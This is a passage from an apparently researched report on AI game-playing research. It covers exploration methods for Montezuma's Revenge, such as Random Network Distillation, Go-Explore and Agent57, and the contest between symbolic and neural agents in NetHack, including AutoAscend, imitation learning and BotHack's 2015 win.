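The formula in step 3 treats the probabilities as ordinary frequencies. If x had appeared N̂ times in n observations, ρ would be N̂/n, and one more appearance would make it (N̂ + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations gives N̂. For example, if the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2 and the bonus is about 0.035. A completely new screen gets a bonus of 0.5, and a screen with a pseudo-count of 100 gets 0.005. Because the model generalises across similar screens, a screen that looks much like earlier ones already counts as partly familiar.

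With the bonus, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames, half as many as the original deep Q-network was trained on. In the later comparison by Burda and colleagues, this method averages 3,700 points and a human player averages 4,753.

### Random Network Distillation

A wrong prediction can also be a sign that an agent has met something new. Researchers had already tried rewarding agents whenever they failed to predict the next screen. But some events are unpredictable however often an agent sees them, so an agent rewarded this way could watch television static forever.

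Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in Montezuma's Revenge. They used "sticky actions", a common test condition in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. It went back and forth between two rooms, collecting the bonus for surprise, and scored about 400 points.

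Their alternative, Random Network Distillation, gives the agent a prediction problem in which chance plays no part:

1. The researchers create a neural network with random settings and never train it. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers, f(x), which have no particular meaning.
2. They train a second network to produce the same numbers from the screens that the agent visits. Its output is g(x).
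3. The agent's bonus is the second network's error, ‖g(x) − f(x)‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

The second network becomes accurate on screens like those it has trained on but stays inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. The first network always produces the same output for the same screen, which removes the television problem.

The agent averaged 8,152 points, while the same learning algorithm without the bonus averaged 2,497. This is good evidence for the sparse-reward explanation, because the two differed in little apart from the reason to explore. Another experiment gave even stronger evidence by hiding the game's points from the agent. Guided only by novelty, it still consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In this game a player has to pick up keys and open doors to see anything new, so an agent that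 looks for novelty scores points by accident.

When the agents received the game's points as well as the bonus, the best ones often found 22 of the 24 rooms. One run visited all 24, finished the first level once and scored 17,500. But the agents rarely saved their keys for the last two doors. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus was enough for short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but too weak for plans that span a whole level. They also noticed that once an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it would start taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a skull or walking between laser gates, presumably because it had rarely survived such risks before.

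The method's bonus fades as the second network learns, a built-in weakness that *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes. If the agent hasn't found the next source of points by then, it again has only the game's rare rewards to learn from.

Pitfall, another Atari game, was even harder. The player runs through 255 jungle scenes that contain only 32 treasures, and many actions lose the player a few points, so ordinary agents learn that standing still is safest. Random Network Distillation scored −3, while an average person scores 6,464.

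### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues, at Uber AI Labs, argued that bonuses failed for two further reasons. One, which they call "detachment", is that an agent can lose track of a promising place. Suppose it starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one and then wanders into the eastern one. By the time it finishes the eastern maze, it may have forgotten how to get back to where it stopped in the western one, and it has already used up the bonus for the screens along that route.

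The other problem, "derailment", arises because agents explore by adding random actions. If getting back to a distant room takes 100 precise moves and each has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the agent carries out the whole sequence only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). It usually dies before it reaches the place where exploring would be useful.

Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping a record of where it has been:

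1. The program shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. Screens that look the same at this size belong to one "cell".
2. It stores every cell it finds in an archive, with the actions that led there, the score and a saved state of the emulator.
3. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
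4. It restores the saved state, which puts the explorer back at that spot immediately.
5. It takes random actions for up to 100 steps, with a 95% chance of repeating the last action each time, and adds any new cells to the archive. If it finds a better route to a known cell, it replaces the old one.
6. After many repetitions, it passes the best sequences of actions to a second phase, which trains a neural network to play reliably when the game varies.

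The first phase uses no neural network. In 100 runs of 1.2 billion frames each, it reached an average of 35 rooms, more than the first level contains, and finished that level in 57 runs. The successful runs took about 11 hours to finish the level on one 22-processor machine.

The resulting sequences are fragile, since one delayed jump can ruin everything that follows. The second phase therefore uses a method that Tim Salimans and Richard Chen developed at OpenAI for learning from a human player's recorded game. Training begins just before the end of the recording, where a few correct moves earn the reward. Once the agent can do that, the starting point moves back a little, and this repeats until the agent starts from the beginning of the game. In OpenAI's example, the agent first starts in front of the key and needs only one jump, then practises from halfway up the ladder, and later from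 the far side of the skull.

This method is further evidence that rare rewards were a large part of the difficulty. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn the route when every practice session starts within reach of a reward.

After the second phase, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points, almost four times the previous best and above the human expert average of 34,900. The test games used sticky actions and started after a random delay, so the networks couldn't simply replay a memorised sequence.

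### From 43,000 to 650,000 points

Ecoffet and colleagues then gave the program some game-specific knowledge. It now distinguished cells by the explorer's position, the room, the level, the keys the explorer was carrying and where those keys came from, rather than by comparing shrunken images. Small handwritten routines read these facts from the screen. The knowledge affected only the archive, and the final network still played from the picture alone.

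The average score rose to 666,474. The program now found 238 rooms in its first phase and finished the first level in under an hour of computing. With the time limit removed, the best run scored 18,003,200 over 1,441 levels, compared with a human record of 1,219,200.

The fifteenfold increase in score exaggerates the difference in skill. Levels after the third are almost identical, so a network that has learned to finish level three can keep going. The networks with game-specific knowledge finished about 50 levels on average, and in many games the time limit stopped them before they ran out of lives. The networks without it always or nearly always finished level one, but only one of the five went on to finish level two. The gain in skill was the ability to get through two more levels, which is still impressive given that the added knowledge was only a few facts about rooms and keys.

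Game-specific knowledge made an even clearer difference on Pitfall. Without it, Go-Explore visited about 22 scenes and found no treasure. Many scenes look nearly identical, so Go-Explore could not distinguish them in the shrunken images. With the room number and the explorer's position, the first phase found all 255 scenes, and the final networks averaged 59,494 points. A later version adjusted the shrinking automatically and averaged 6,954 points without game-specific knowledge, just above the average human score.

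### The dispute over saved states

When Uber announced Go-Explore in late 2018, other researchers questioned whether its comparison with other algorithms was fair. Atari games are deterministic, so the same actions from the same state always have the same result. Go-Explore relied on this in its first phase and also restored saved states, which a person at the console cannot do. Most competing algorithms had to return to earlier states by playing, in a game that varied during both training and testing.

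The objection is about both whether the program cheated and what it achieved. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), a paper that borrows the method for safety testing, calls the first phase "essentially a biased random tree search". On this description, Go-Explore found a solution by search and then trained a network on it, which is a different achievement from learning to explore.

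Restoring a saved state also avoids the steps needed to replay the route to it. *TopoExplore* (2026), a paper on exploration, describes the limits on an agent that has to start again from the beginning after every T steps. If replaying the route to a chosen cell takes ℓ steps, only T − ℓ remain for exploring. With 1,000 steps and a cell 900 steps away, the agent has 100 left, and it can never reach a place more than 1,000 steps from the start. An agent that restores the state has all 1,000 steps left, wherever the cell is. In Go-Explore, restoring states instead of replaying actions cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.

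In the 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues replied that a robot that has to learn in the real world can't go back to an earlier moment, but most robots train in a simulator first. They saw no reason to forbid a useful feature of the simulator if the robot works reliably afterwards. They suggested separate benchmarks for the two cases and claimed success only in the one that allows deterministic training. This is a reasonable answer for engineers, but it leaves open whether Go-Explore needed the saved states to succeed.

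They took up that question in a second paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), which *Nature* published in 2021. The preprint describes a version that never restores a saved game state. Instead, it trains a neural network to travel to a chosen cell by following the best route found so far, cell by cell, in a game that varies throughout training. It then explores from that cell, either by taking random actions or by using the network to head for further cells. Using the network discovered over four times as many new cells as random actions did, because a network that has learned to cross one obstacle can reuse that skill.

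This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, well above the human averages. The result counters the claim that Go-Explore's success depended entirely on saved states. The improved version that restored states averaged 1,731,645 and 102,571, so saved states still helped a lot, although the scores of the version without them were still rising when training ended.

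The reply is incomplete because each version of Go-Explore lacked only one of the two aids. The experiments show that it could do without saved states or without game-specific knowledge, but they don't show that it could do without both.

### Agent57

DeepMind's Agent57, announced in March 2020, used neither. It was designed to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set with one learning method and the same settings. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) mention Go-Explore among methods that "side-step the exploration problem" through handcrafted features, game-specific knowledge or privileged training.

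Some Atari games reward constant exploration, and others reward a player who sticks to what works. Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies, or ways of playing, and decides during training which to use. Policy j tries to maximise

r + βⱼ × b,

where r is the game's points, b is a bonus for novelty and βⱼ says how much policy j cares about it. The values range from 0, for a policy that only wants points, to 0.3. The bonus is high for screens that are new within the current game, and Random Network Distillation increases it by up to five times for screens that are rare in the whole of training.

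The policies also differ in how much weight they give distant rewards, which γ in the deep Q-network's formula sets. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about a third of its value. At 0.9999, the highest setting, a reward 10,000 steps away, or about eleven minutes of play, counts for as much. The exploring policies use a lower γ because new screens turn up more often than points.

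To choose a policy for the next game, Agent57 uses a bandit algorithm. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler who faces several has to divide the money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. The algorithm usually picks the policy with the highest value of

(average recent score of policy j) + √(1 / number of recent games with policy j).

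The second term favours policies that the agent has rarely tried recently. The formula counts only recent games, because the best policy changes as the agent learns. During training, the agent ignores the formula half of the time and picks a policy at random. So the agent can explore a game early on and switch to collecting points later, without a researcher deciding when to switch.

Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, or more than two and a half years of continuous play. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall were among the six that took longer. Agent57 scored 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge, according to HyperAI's *Atari Games On Atari 2600 Montezumas Revenge*, a list of published results. A related agent without a novelty bonus scored 567 in DeepMind's experiments. An earlier design with the bonus but without the bandit scored 11,540, so the bandit seems to have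 helped Agent57 more on other games than on this one.

DeepMind tested Agent57 without sticky actions. Ecoffet and colleagues objected to this in the 2020 paper because they consider such conditions easier and mostly deterministic. Their objection also bears on whether Agent57 fulfilled the survey's Atari forecast.

The table compares the average scores on Montezuma's Revenge. Test conditions differed, so small gaps mean little.

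| Player | Average score | Game-specific knowledge | Restored saved states in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without an exploration method | 2,500 or less | No | No |
| Count-based bonus (2016) | 3,700 | No | No |
| Average person | 4,753 | | |
| Random Network Distillation (2018) | 8,152 | No | No |
| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 | No | No |
| Human expert | 34,900 | | |
| Go-Explore (2019) | 43,763 | No | Yes |
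| Go-Explore with a trained return policy (2020) | 97,728 | Yes | No |
| Go-Explore (2019) | 666,474 | Yes | Yes |
| Go-Explore (2020) | 1,731,645 | Yes | Yes |

Agents outscored the average person in 2018, but none in the table outscored the expert without game-specific knowledge or saved states. HyperAI's list also includes a 2023 successor to Random Network Distillation that scored 21,565, which is closer to the expert's score but still below it. When machines "mastered" the game therefore depends on which person they had to beat and what help they were allowed. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the usual human scores may underestimate what people can do.

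### What people already know

Rare rewards can't be the whole explanation, because people play the same game with the same rewards and don't need two years of practice to find the first key. An obvious difference is that people already have some idea of what a key and a ladder are for, so they treat the key as a goal before it earns them any points.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much such knowledge matters. People played altered versions of a sample game, each of which hid a certain kind of visual clue. Removing some of the clues raised the time people took to finish from about two minutes to over twenty. The most important knowledge was quite general, including the expectation that distinct objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

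The game took about ten times longer to solve with the altered pictures, even though the rewards were no rarer. This suggests that whether a reward is too rare to learn from depends on what the player already knows. An agent that starts with random settings has no reason to go to the key, because it can't tell the key from any other patch of coloured pixels. Novelty bonuses partly make up for this by rewarding the agent for visiting anything unfamiliar. Go-Explore does so more directly, by using facts about rooms and keys.

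The study used its own sample game, so it doesn't show how long people would take on Montezuma's Revenge without these clues. Visual knowledge also doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between people and agents, because twenty minutes is only 72,000 frames at Atari speed, a tiny fraction of what the agents used. People without the familiar clues can still form a guess, test it and remember the result, and the agents of 2015 to 2020 did little of this.

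### Language models that write a copy of the game

By 2025, programs had already set the record scores, and some researchers were studying how quickly a program could learn how the game works. One approach gives a language model a short record of play and has it write a world model, which is code that predicts what will happen next in the game. A planning program can then test actions in this code before taking them in the game.

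Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, build such a model out of many small programs, or "experts". One might state, for instance, that the explorer falls when there is nothing underneath. Each expert i gives every possible next state s a probability pᵢ(s), and the system multiplies these together:

P(s) ∝ p₁(s)^w₁ × p₂(s)^w₂ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ

The weight wᵢ determines an expert's influence. An expert with zero weight has no effect on the predictions, so the system can discard a bad rule without rewriting the others. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that the method learned from only a few observations, and that an agent planning with it played Montezuma's Revenge and Pong efficiently and handled levels it had not seen.

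Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) judged the accuracy of these models less favorably in *Mind-Studio*. In their system, also called Mind-Studio, a language model writes one complete program that runs independently of the real game. They started the program and the Atari emulator from the same state and compared what happened over the next few steps. For the actions the agent chose on Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio predicted the next state correctly 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. Mind-Studio also passed their checks on five of eight subgoals.

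The 0.3% figure is hard to reconcile with the efficient play that Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe. A strict comparison may count a prediction as wrong because of details that don't matter for planning, and Dong and colleagues designed the test themselves, and their own system did better on it. Even so, a program that mispredicts half of the next states is unreliable for planning a route hundreds of steps long.

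These systems address the lack of prior knowledge more directly than a novelty bonus does. A language model has read about keys, ladders and skulls, and can write a rule about them after seeing very little play. It has probably also read walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge, a famous game from 1984. A good result on the game alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model used general knowledge of the kind Dubey and colleagues studied or remembered facts about this game.

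## NetHack in 2021: the explanation that learned agents lacked knowledge a programmer could write down

A player of Montezuma's Revenge needs to know what a key is for, and a NetHack player needs far more knowledge of this kind. A floating eye, for example, is harmless until the player hits it with a sword, which paralyses the player and usually leads to death. Most people learn such facts from other players or from the game's wiki. A programmer can write them into a symbolic bot as rules, but a neural agent that starts with random settings has to discover them through play, mostly from games in which it dies.

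Symbolic bots beat neural agents in a 2021 NetHack contest. According to the organisers, one of the main reasons was that the neural agents lacked knowledge that programmers could write into the bots. Researchers have since tested this explanation by training networks on billions of the winning bot's moves.

### Why NetHack is hard

Go-Explore's method of finding one good series of moves and then training a network on it would fail in NetHack, because every game has a new dungeon. The game is also long. According to *MiniHack the Planet* (2021), which introduces simplified NetHack tasks, a player must descend through more than 50 generated levels to get the Amulet, climb back out with it, and then survive five difficult final levels. People often take years to win for the first time, even with the wiki's help.

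NetHack also hides what many objects do. It shuffles the descriptions of potions, scrolls, rings and wands at the start of each game, so a ruby potion may heal the player in one game and blind them in the next. Experienced players can often identify an object indirectly, for instance from its price in a shop. The screen shows only the current level, so the player has to remember where the stairs, shops and altars are on the other levels.

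People usually take between 10,000 and 100,000 turns to win NetHack, according to *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026). *Dungeons and Data* (2022), which presents a large collection of recorded games, describes NetHack games as ten to a hundred times longer than games of StarCraft II. Because death is permanent, small risks add up over that many turns. A player with a 90% chance of surviving each 1,000 turns would have a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about one in 200, of surviving 50,000.

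In 2020, researchers at Facebook and several universities released the NetHack Learning Environment, which lets a program play the original game at high speed. The program receives the text screen that people see, along with lists of objects and statistics in a form easier for code to read, and replies with key presses. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) reports in its acknowledgements that 863,918,816 simulated adventurers had died in the project so far.

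### The 2021 contest

The researchers then organised the NetHack Challenge, a contest at NeurIPS 2021. Facebook AI's *Launching the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021* (2021) promoted the contest as the "most accessible grand challenge" in AI research, since NetHack is hard to win but takes little computing power to simulate. Teams could build and train their agents however they liked. Time and computing limits applied only when the finished agents played.

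*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's rules and results. The four prize tracks were for the best overall agent, the best neural agent, the best symbolic agent, and the best agent from an academic laboratory or independent researcher. No agent could enter both the neural and symbolic tracks, because the organisers wanted a direct contest between the two kinds of method.

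The judges ranked agents first by games won, then by median score and then by mean score. The game awards points for actions such as killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In the development phase, from June to October, each submission played 512 games within two hours. The best 15 entries in each track qualified for the final phase, in which each agent played 4,096 games over a day.

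The contest rotated agents through NetHack's 13 roles, which include strong fighters such as the Valkyrie and weak characters such as the Tourist. Because the main measure was the median, a team gained more by keeping its Tourists alive a little longer than by playing a few brilliant games as a Valkyrie.

The contest drew 483 registrations and 631 submissions. The organisers supplied two working neural agents as starting points, and most teams built on one of them. Symbolic teams had to write their bots from scratch, often in many thousands of lines of code.

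### How far ahead the symbolic bots were

No agent won a game in more than half a million attempts, according to the contest's website, NetHack Challenge (2021). Symbolic bots took the first three places overall, followed by the best three entries from the neural track. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300. Hambro and colleagues report that this was nearly three times the median of the best neural entry, and that the symbolic track's best single game scored about five times as high as the neural track's.

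Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the symbolic lead at more than four times in median score. The two figures probably refer to different neural agents. The winner of the neural track, RAPH, was a hybrid that used a neural network only for fighting and left the rest to handwritten code. Piterbarg and colleagues treat the third-placed neural entry, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, as the best agent that learned entirely from data. (Its name has nothing to do with OpenAI's later model.)

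The order within the neural track fits the knowledge explanation. RAPH, which had the most handwritten code, came first. A team from the Korean company Kakao Brain came second. It trained its networks from scratch but gave them a hand-designed set of actions and special rewards for five of the weaker roles, such as a bonus for Wizards that killed monsters with spells. Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, which had the least help, came third. Three entries are too few to prove much, since the teams also differed in skill and computing power.

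The backgrounds of the best symbolic programmers also support the explanation. The organisers were surprised to find that these programmers often had long experience with machine learning. Both winning symbolic teams said they had meant to enter the neural track but found that "their symbolic methods scaled much better". The symbolic lead therefore can't be explained simply by people who understood neural networks staying away.

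Hambro and colleagues give several reasons for the result. A programmer could write a routine such as "find Minetown", a town in one of the dungeon's branches, and specify when to use it. Symbolic bots could also store everything they had seen and look it up thousands of turns later. Neural agents had to learn such routines, and what to remember, from the score alone. Nobody had a good way to give them the wiki's facts about armour or monsters until later, when language models trained on the wiki offered one.

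These reasons include more than a lack of facts. An agent given every monster's strength could still play badly because it forgot where the stairs were or couldn't follow a plan through.

### How AutoAscend plays

AutoAscend reads the messages on the screen and records the layout of every level it has visited, the contents of its bags, the age of corpses and which monsters are peaceful. NetHack's controls depend on context, so throwing a dagger takes three key presses: one to throw, one to choose the dagger and one for the direction. Its programmers combined such sequences into single commands.

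The bot chooses among 11 main strategies, which share many smaller routines. Each strategy has conditions for when it should start and when another may interrupt it. For example, if a monster comes into view while AutoAscend is exploring a level, the fighting strategy takes over. If the bot's health falls too low, emergency healing interrupts the fight, and the bot drinks a healing potion, casts a simple healing spell or prays. Once the danger has passed, exploration can resume.

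The bot's fighting strategy compares 34 actions. The bot can move, strike, shoot or fire a wand's ray in any of eight directions, which makes 32. It can also wait, or write the word "Elbereth" (from Tolkien) on the floor, which scares off many monsters. A handwritten formula scores each action, and the bot takes the one with the highest score. The programmers took the rules for damage from NetHack's code and the wiki. They also wrote exceptions, such as never hitting a floating eye and not shooting when a pet is in the way.

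AutoAscend eats according to three rules:

1. If there is a fresh, safe corpse on the ground, eat until full.
2. If there isn't and the adventurer is hungry, eat rations from the bag.
3. If the adventurer is about to faint from hunger, pray, but only if at least 500 turns have passed since the last prayer.

Hambro and colleagues write that these rules improved results considerably, especially for roles that are weak in combat. The bot also identifies objects by their shop prices, and wands by what happens when it engraves with them. It can solve Sokoban, a dungeon branch where the player pushes boulders into holes, and it checks for monsters before each push.

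AutoAscend's overall plan is cautious. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), it stays on the first dungeon level until it reaches experience level 8, then descends quickly. This gives weak characters time to grow stronger and suits a contest that rewards a good median score.

AutoAscend's programmers suggested that a network trained by reinforcement learning might one day choose fighting moves better than their formula. RAPH already worked much like this, with a network choosing among 19 moves whenever a monster was near and rules handling eating, exploring and equipment. It scored about a third as much as AutoAscend, but the two bots' handwritten parts also differed, so the comparison isn't a clean test of learned fighting against written rules.

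### Training networks to copy AutoAscend

If neural agents fell behind because they had to discover everything for themselves, showing them how a good player plays should help. Piterbarg and colleagues tried this with demonstrations from AutoAscend. They added about a dozen lines to its code to record the strategy behind each key press, then ran it for 109,907 games. The resulting dataset, HiHack, contains about 3.2 billion moves, each labeled with its strategy.

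The main training method was behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the teacher's next move. If h is what the network has seen so far and a is the key that AutoAscend pressed, training minimises the average of

−log π(a | h),

where π(a | h) is the probability that the network gave to that key. The penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave the right key a 50% chance and about 0.1 if it gave it 90%. This method needs no game rewards at all, so rare rewards can't hold the network back.

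The researchers tested whether strategy labels helped by comparing a network that predicts only the key press with one that first predicts which strategy AutoAscend is following, then uses a smaller network for that strategy to choose the key. They also compared an LSTM, a network that carries a running summary of the game from move to move, with a larger design that added a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Finally, they trained the networks by reinforcement learning while continuing to train them to copy AutoAscend.

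Each network trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor. The table gives the average results over six training runs.

| Agent | Mean score, copying only | Median score, copying only | Mean score, with practice | Median score, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 658 | 403 | 1,204 | 779 |
| LSTM with strategy labels | 931 | 614 | 1,551 | 972 |
| Transformer and LSTM | 1,318 | 914 | 1,326 | 887 |
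| Transformer and LSTM with strategy labels | 1,151 | 731 | 1,346 | 894 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 4,918 | | |

Strategy labels raised the plain LSTM's mean score by about 40%. An LSTM with an equally large final stage but no labels didn't improve, so the extra size didn't cause the gain. But the labels made the transformer worse when it was trained only to copy recorded games. Piterbarg and colleagues think the LSTM was learning too little from the data and the labels gave it useful structure, while the transformer was already fitting the recorded games too closely.

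Adding a transformer doubled the mean score, but doubling the number of its layers lowered the score. More data also had limited value. The researchers trained on between 10 and 100,000 games, and the mean score levelled off at roughly 1,000.

AutoAscend still scored more than five times as much as the best network, and it reached dungeon level 3 on average, while the networks rarely left the first level. Even RAPH had outscored these networks in 2021, with a median of roughly 1,800 if the organisers' ratio is right. Piterbarg and colleagues had avoided handwritten aids like RAPH's because they wanted results that would apply outside NetHack.

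This is strong evidence that rare rewards weren't the only difficulty in NetHack. It is less clear what it implies about knowledge. AutoAscend's moves reflect what its programmers knew, but a record of key presses doesn't include the reasons for them. A network trained on these records may see the bot walk past a corpse without learning that the corpse was too old to eat.

Small errors also matter more in a long game. The median game in the dataset has about 27,500 moves, so a network that chose the right key 99% of the time would make about 275 mistakes. Some would lead to situations that AutoAscend would never get into, so its recorded games don't show what to do there. Practice lets a network learn from its own mistakes, which may be why it helped the LSTMs so much.

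### Larger networks and more data

Two days of training on one processor is modest, and the networks might have needed more. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) by training networks of many sizes to copy AutoAscend. They collected more of its games, about 55 billion moves in total, and measured how the results changed with the amount of computation.

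The best way to use more computation was to increase the size of the network and the amount of data by about the same factor. Based on curves fitted to NetHack scores, ten times as much computation called for a network about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.1 times as many moves. New networks sized using these curves scored slightly better than predicted.

Their best network averaged 7,784 points as a human Monk, one of the easier roles. The previous best for a network trained only by copying was 4,504, and AutoAscend averaged 17,274 in the same role. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above, which cover all roles. The new network reached 45% of the score of AutoAscend, the bot it copied, so part of the gap that Piterbarg and colleagues found came from too little training or too little data.

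But the curves also suggest that scale alone wouldn't close the gap. Tuyls and colleagues describe the best average score R for an amount of computation C as

R = 1 / (a × C^γ + b),

where a, b and γ are fitted numbers and γ is negative. As C grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and R approaches 1/b. For NetHack, this ceiling is well below AutoAscend's score. On the Atari games they tested, the networks caught up with their teachers.

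Tuyls and colleagues suspected that the networks didn't receive or retain all the information AutoAscend used. Predictions of its moves improved as the network used more past steps, up to about 4,096, far more than most earlier networks could use well. Predictions also improved when the network received a list of the adventurer's possessions, which AutoAscend consults constantly but most earlier work had left out. So some of the "missing knowledge" was information about the current game, which general knowledge of NetHack couldn't replace.

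Practice after copying raised the score further. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) took a network that had copied more than 115 billion of AutoAscend's moves and trained it further by reinforcement learning, adding methods to preserve the copied skills. Without them, a network can forget how to handle later situations because it spends its practice early in the game. Tuyls and colleagues list a score of 10,588 for this approach, about 61% of AutoAscend's.

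### Learning without a teacher

Other researchers kept trying to train agents without using AutoAscend's games. The 2021 training runs had been short by later standards. Kakao Brain trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps on 16 graphics processors, which takes about 28 hours at its reported speed of 100,000 frames per second.

In April 2026, Matthews and colleagues reported agents that had practised for 40 billion steps, or about 1.5 million games of the length that AutoAscend typically plays. They built on the method in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), in which a high-level controller repeatedly chooses one of several goals for a lower-level player to pursue. Their version lets the controller mix the goals. There are five rewards: for uncovering new parts of the map, going back up a level, putting on better armour, eating and gaining experience.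 The controller chooses a weight ρ for each, and the lower-level player then tries to maximise

ρ₁R₁ + ρ₂R₂ + ρ₃R₃ + ρ₄R₄ + ρ₅R₅

for between 1 and 128 steps before the controller chooses again. With three possible values for each weight, there are 243 combinations instead of five separate goals.

The agent explored more of the early dungeon than its competitors. It often visited both the Gnomish Mines and the Oracle's level, which are on different branches, and it found the entrance to Sokoban about twice as often as the next best agent. A player who has reached all three places still has most of the game ahead.

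Matthews and colleagues found little sign that the high-level controller helped with planning. Increasing the weight it gave to distant rewards hardly changed the results. They concluded that the controller helped by leading the agent to explore more.

An agent without a controller benefited from looking further ahead up to γ = 0.9995, but its performance collapsed at higher values. Even at 0.9995, a reward 10,000 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value, so a win that takes tens of thousands of turns has little influence on early decisions.

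The five rewards also give the agent knowledge. To design them, the researchers had to know that players sometimes need to go back up and that armour and food matter. They supplied far less knowledge than AutoAscend's programmers did, but the agent didn't discover these goals by itself.

### Whether the score measures progress

The contest's ranking depended on points because nobody won. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that researchers also train on the score, because a reward for winning alone would be too sparse. But an agent can earn points without getting closer to a win by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear, as many contest entries did.

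Some teams went further to protect their median scores. Their agents stopped playing once they had enough points, which saved time for other games, and several avoided the stairs altogether. Hambro and colleagues think this is partly why so many adventurers starved, since a player who doesn't explore soon runs out of food.

An expert can also win with a low score. The lowest possible score for a win is 12,200, while the average human win scores about 6.98 million. One in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000, well above that minimum, yet AutoAscend rarely got beyond the tenth level. Later work often reports another measure alongside the game's score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), for instance, adds a progression score, which uses human games to estimate how far a player has got.

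This objection makes the contest a weaker test of who was closer to winning. The symbolic bots still had a lead, though, because AutoAscend also went deeper than the networks that Piterbarg and colleagues trained to copy it. Those networks would have avoided the stairs only by copying AutoAscend, which stays on the first level for a long time. Most of them probably died before they were strong enough to leave.

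A more serious limitation is that AutoAscend also came nowhere near winning. Its median score was only a little better than a beginner's, and its rules mostly cover the early game. Written knowledge helped a program survive longer in the contest, but we can't tell from that whether more rules of the same kind would have been enough to win.

### BotHack's win in 2015

A symbolic bot had already won NetHack more than six years before the contest. *BotHack*, the programmer krajj7's page with the bot's code and a log of its progress, dates the bot's first win to 25 January 2015. The NetHack Wiki page *Bot* gives the same date and lists that win as the first by any bot.

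The log records what a single programmer added in less than a year. In April 2014, BotHack wandered around the first level until it starved. By June it could reach Minetown, where it usually died because it had no fighting tactics. Over the following months, krajj7 added facts about monsters and objects, many of them from two earlier bots, Saiph and TAEB. BotHack became able to eat safely, identify objects from shop prices and solve Sokoban. In October it won in the game's debugging mode, with powerful equipment from the start. By late December it could reach the castle, at least 25 levels down, "fairly regularly" without such help.

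The final addition was an exploit called pudding farming. A black pudding splits in two when a player hits it with an iron weapon, and in older versions of NetHack each dead pudding could leave an object behind. A patient player could breed and kill puddings for an almost endless supply of equipment. The new routine and the first win appear in the same log entry, so the exploit probably enabled the win. Slightly modified versions of the bot won again in June 2015, once as a Samurai and once as a Knight.

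Pudding farming makes the win less impressive as general play, but it fits the knowledge explanation well. Players had already discovered the trick, so krajj7 could write it down. A neural agent would have had to find a black pudding, survive the fight and notice that the fight was worth repeating hundreds of times. Even before using the trick, BotHack had gone far deeper into the dungeon than AutoAscend later would. But krajj7 was trying to win, while AutoAscend's programmers had to score well with every role.

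Some later bots relied on even narrower tricks. SWAGGINZZZ, a bot from 2019, used a database built by its makers to find the starting value of the game's random number generator from the adventurer's first possessions. That value made supposedly random events predictable.

NetHack's developers have since removed many such weaknesses. Hambro and colleagues knew of no bot that had won version 3.6.6, which the contest used. In 2026, Matthews and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, only people had ever beaten the game. That may be true of the version in the NetHack Learning Environment at the time, but BotHack had beaten an earlier version.

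## The explanation that too little effort was made

If one programmer could build a bot that won NetHack, perhaps AI was slow to beat some of these games because few people with money and computers tried.

This argument is strongest for Angry Birds. The 2016 survey asked what a well-equipped laboratory could do if it chose to, and no leading laboratory is publicly known to have tried. People beat programs written by small university teams, but that doesn't show they would have beaten one from DeepMind or OpenAI.

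StarCraft is a good precedent for this explanation. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that programmers had been entering bots in StarCraft contests for about a decade, but no bot had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. The best bots lost even with superhuman advantages, such as seeing the whole map at once or issuing tens of thousands of commands a minute. Then DeepMind took up the game, and in 2019 its program AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of the ranked players on the European server.

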